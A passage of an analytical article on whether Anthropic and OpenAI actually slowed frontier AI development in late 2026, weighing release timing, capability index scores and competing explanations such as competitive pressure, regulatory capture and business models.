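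A long pause in releases would be expensive for Anthropic. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the pause applies to the general release of new advanced models, and Mills's sources say that Anthropic has much stronger ones ready or in testing. For now, the company's public model is as good as its best rival, so few customers have a reason to leave. Continuing the pause will be a harder decision when a competitor releases a clearly better model.

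### The models of November

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, eight weeks after Amodei's first essay. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave it a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in *The Epoch Brief* of November 11. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Epoch reported on November 17 that the new model had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

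The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would have gained about 2.6 points between September 3 and November 9; it actually gained five. Two models are too few to establish a new rate of progress, but their scores don't suggest that the public frontier had slowed.

It would be unfair to call these releases broken promises. A frontier model takes months to train and test, so both were probably well under way by September 12, and Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast. But both companies had said that capabilities were advancing too quickly, and they could have held a finished model back for longer, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in the spring. Instead, each released a stronger model within about two months.

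A spokesperson told Mills that OpenAI has since adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Altman has also praised Pachocki's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development.

The warnings had even less visible effect on the choice between agents and services. The steps Anthropic announced in November affect when it trains a model, releases it and starts using it for research, but none would replace a general agent with a set of bounded services. The September essays and endorsements were also about speed. Drexler's alternative, in which developers keep the capabilities and give up the open-ended agent, was hardly part of the debate.

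### Competing explanations

The most sympathetic reading is that the leaders meant what they said but felt trapped. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, says the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. He also blames the stock market, since AI shares fell in the week after Amodei's essay, and describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that someone will eventually invent anything that can be invented.

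This reading explains why the leaders asked for rules that would bind everyone and did so little on their own. It explains OpenAI's dots less well. Competition gives OpenAI a reason to launch them, but it isn't obvious that briefly delaying one product would have made the company fall behind its rivals. Anthropic's shares also rose about 8% on the morning it announced its delays. Investors may therefore punish a slowdown of the whole industry but tolerate, or even like, a modest one by a single company that looks responsible.

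In September, David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, everyone would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests, for example by making it hard for new companies to compete. New York legislator Alex Bores also warned that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

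Anthropic could gain from the law Amodei wants, because it would already have the staff and evaluators to comply, and stricter export controls would hold back its Chinese rivals. But other details don't fit Sacks's theory well. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare most small competitors. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause. A company seeking comfortable regulation would normally ask for the opposite on both points. Anthropic's November steps also partly meet Sacks's challenge. Sacks had praised the voluntary accord in September as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

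Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, prefers a commercial explanation. He suggests that spending billions on a race to build the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. This argument has some merit. If cheaper models soon catch up with every new one, a developer might earn more by selling a reliable product for longer than by rushing to replace it. If all its rivals slow down too, it can wait without losing customers. However, slower training wouldn't cancel the developers' enormous computing contracts, which weakens the explanation.

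Other critics accept that the concern is real but say the response is far too small. Mowshowitz calls the standard at the "top" of Anthropic's race "woefully inadequate", so he thinks spreading it doesn't justify speeding up the whole field. Häggström wants the companies to stop altogether. On the day of Anthropic's listing, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, Nolan reports, and Coxon spoke to them. A few days earlier, a coalition organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI developer.

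In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10 from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, all the authors expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They evidently did not think the September essay and the accord amounted to one, though they were writing before Anthropic announced its delays.

These explanations can all be partly true. Amodei might sincerely fear a catastrophe, want a law that also suits Anthropic, and choose delays that his company can withstand. The explanations differ most in what they predict when restraint becomes expensive. If the leaders are sincere but trapped by competition, a rule that bound every rival should be enough to make them slow down sharply, and they should keep supporting it once it starts to cost them money. If they mainly want an advantage, their support should fade as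 soon as the rule limits their own research. No such rule existed by early December, so nobody has been able to test these predictions.

### The speed nobody can observe

We can't tell from the index whether the alarm slowed the companies, because we don't know how fast they would have moved without it. If AI-assisted research would have raised the top score by 35 points a year and caution reduced this to 27, the score would still be rising about twice as fast as before, and it would look as though nobody had held back. The METR estimate that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast doesn't help either, because it covers a period that began almost a year before the September essay.

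The alarm can also get credit for delays that would have happened without it. Anthropic, for example, might have had to postpone pretraining because its new computers were late or an experiment had failed. Anthropic says it postponed for safety, and there is no evidence against that, but outsiders haven't seen the original schedule. A shortage of computing power can also delay releases.

Public models are also an increasingly poor guide to what developers have built. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest systems internal, public models' scores could level off while research inside the companies speeds up. This would look like restraint from outside, even though the unreleased agents would have the most influence over future AI.

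The embedded evaluators are best placed to find out more. They could compare a company's plans from before September with what it did afterwards, and check how much computing power it moved from capability research to safety. Anthropic is due to decide in January whether to start pretraining or extend the delay. Amodei has said that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security, but it will judge that progress itself.
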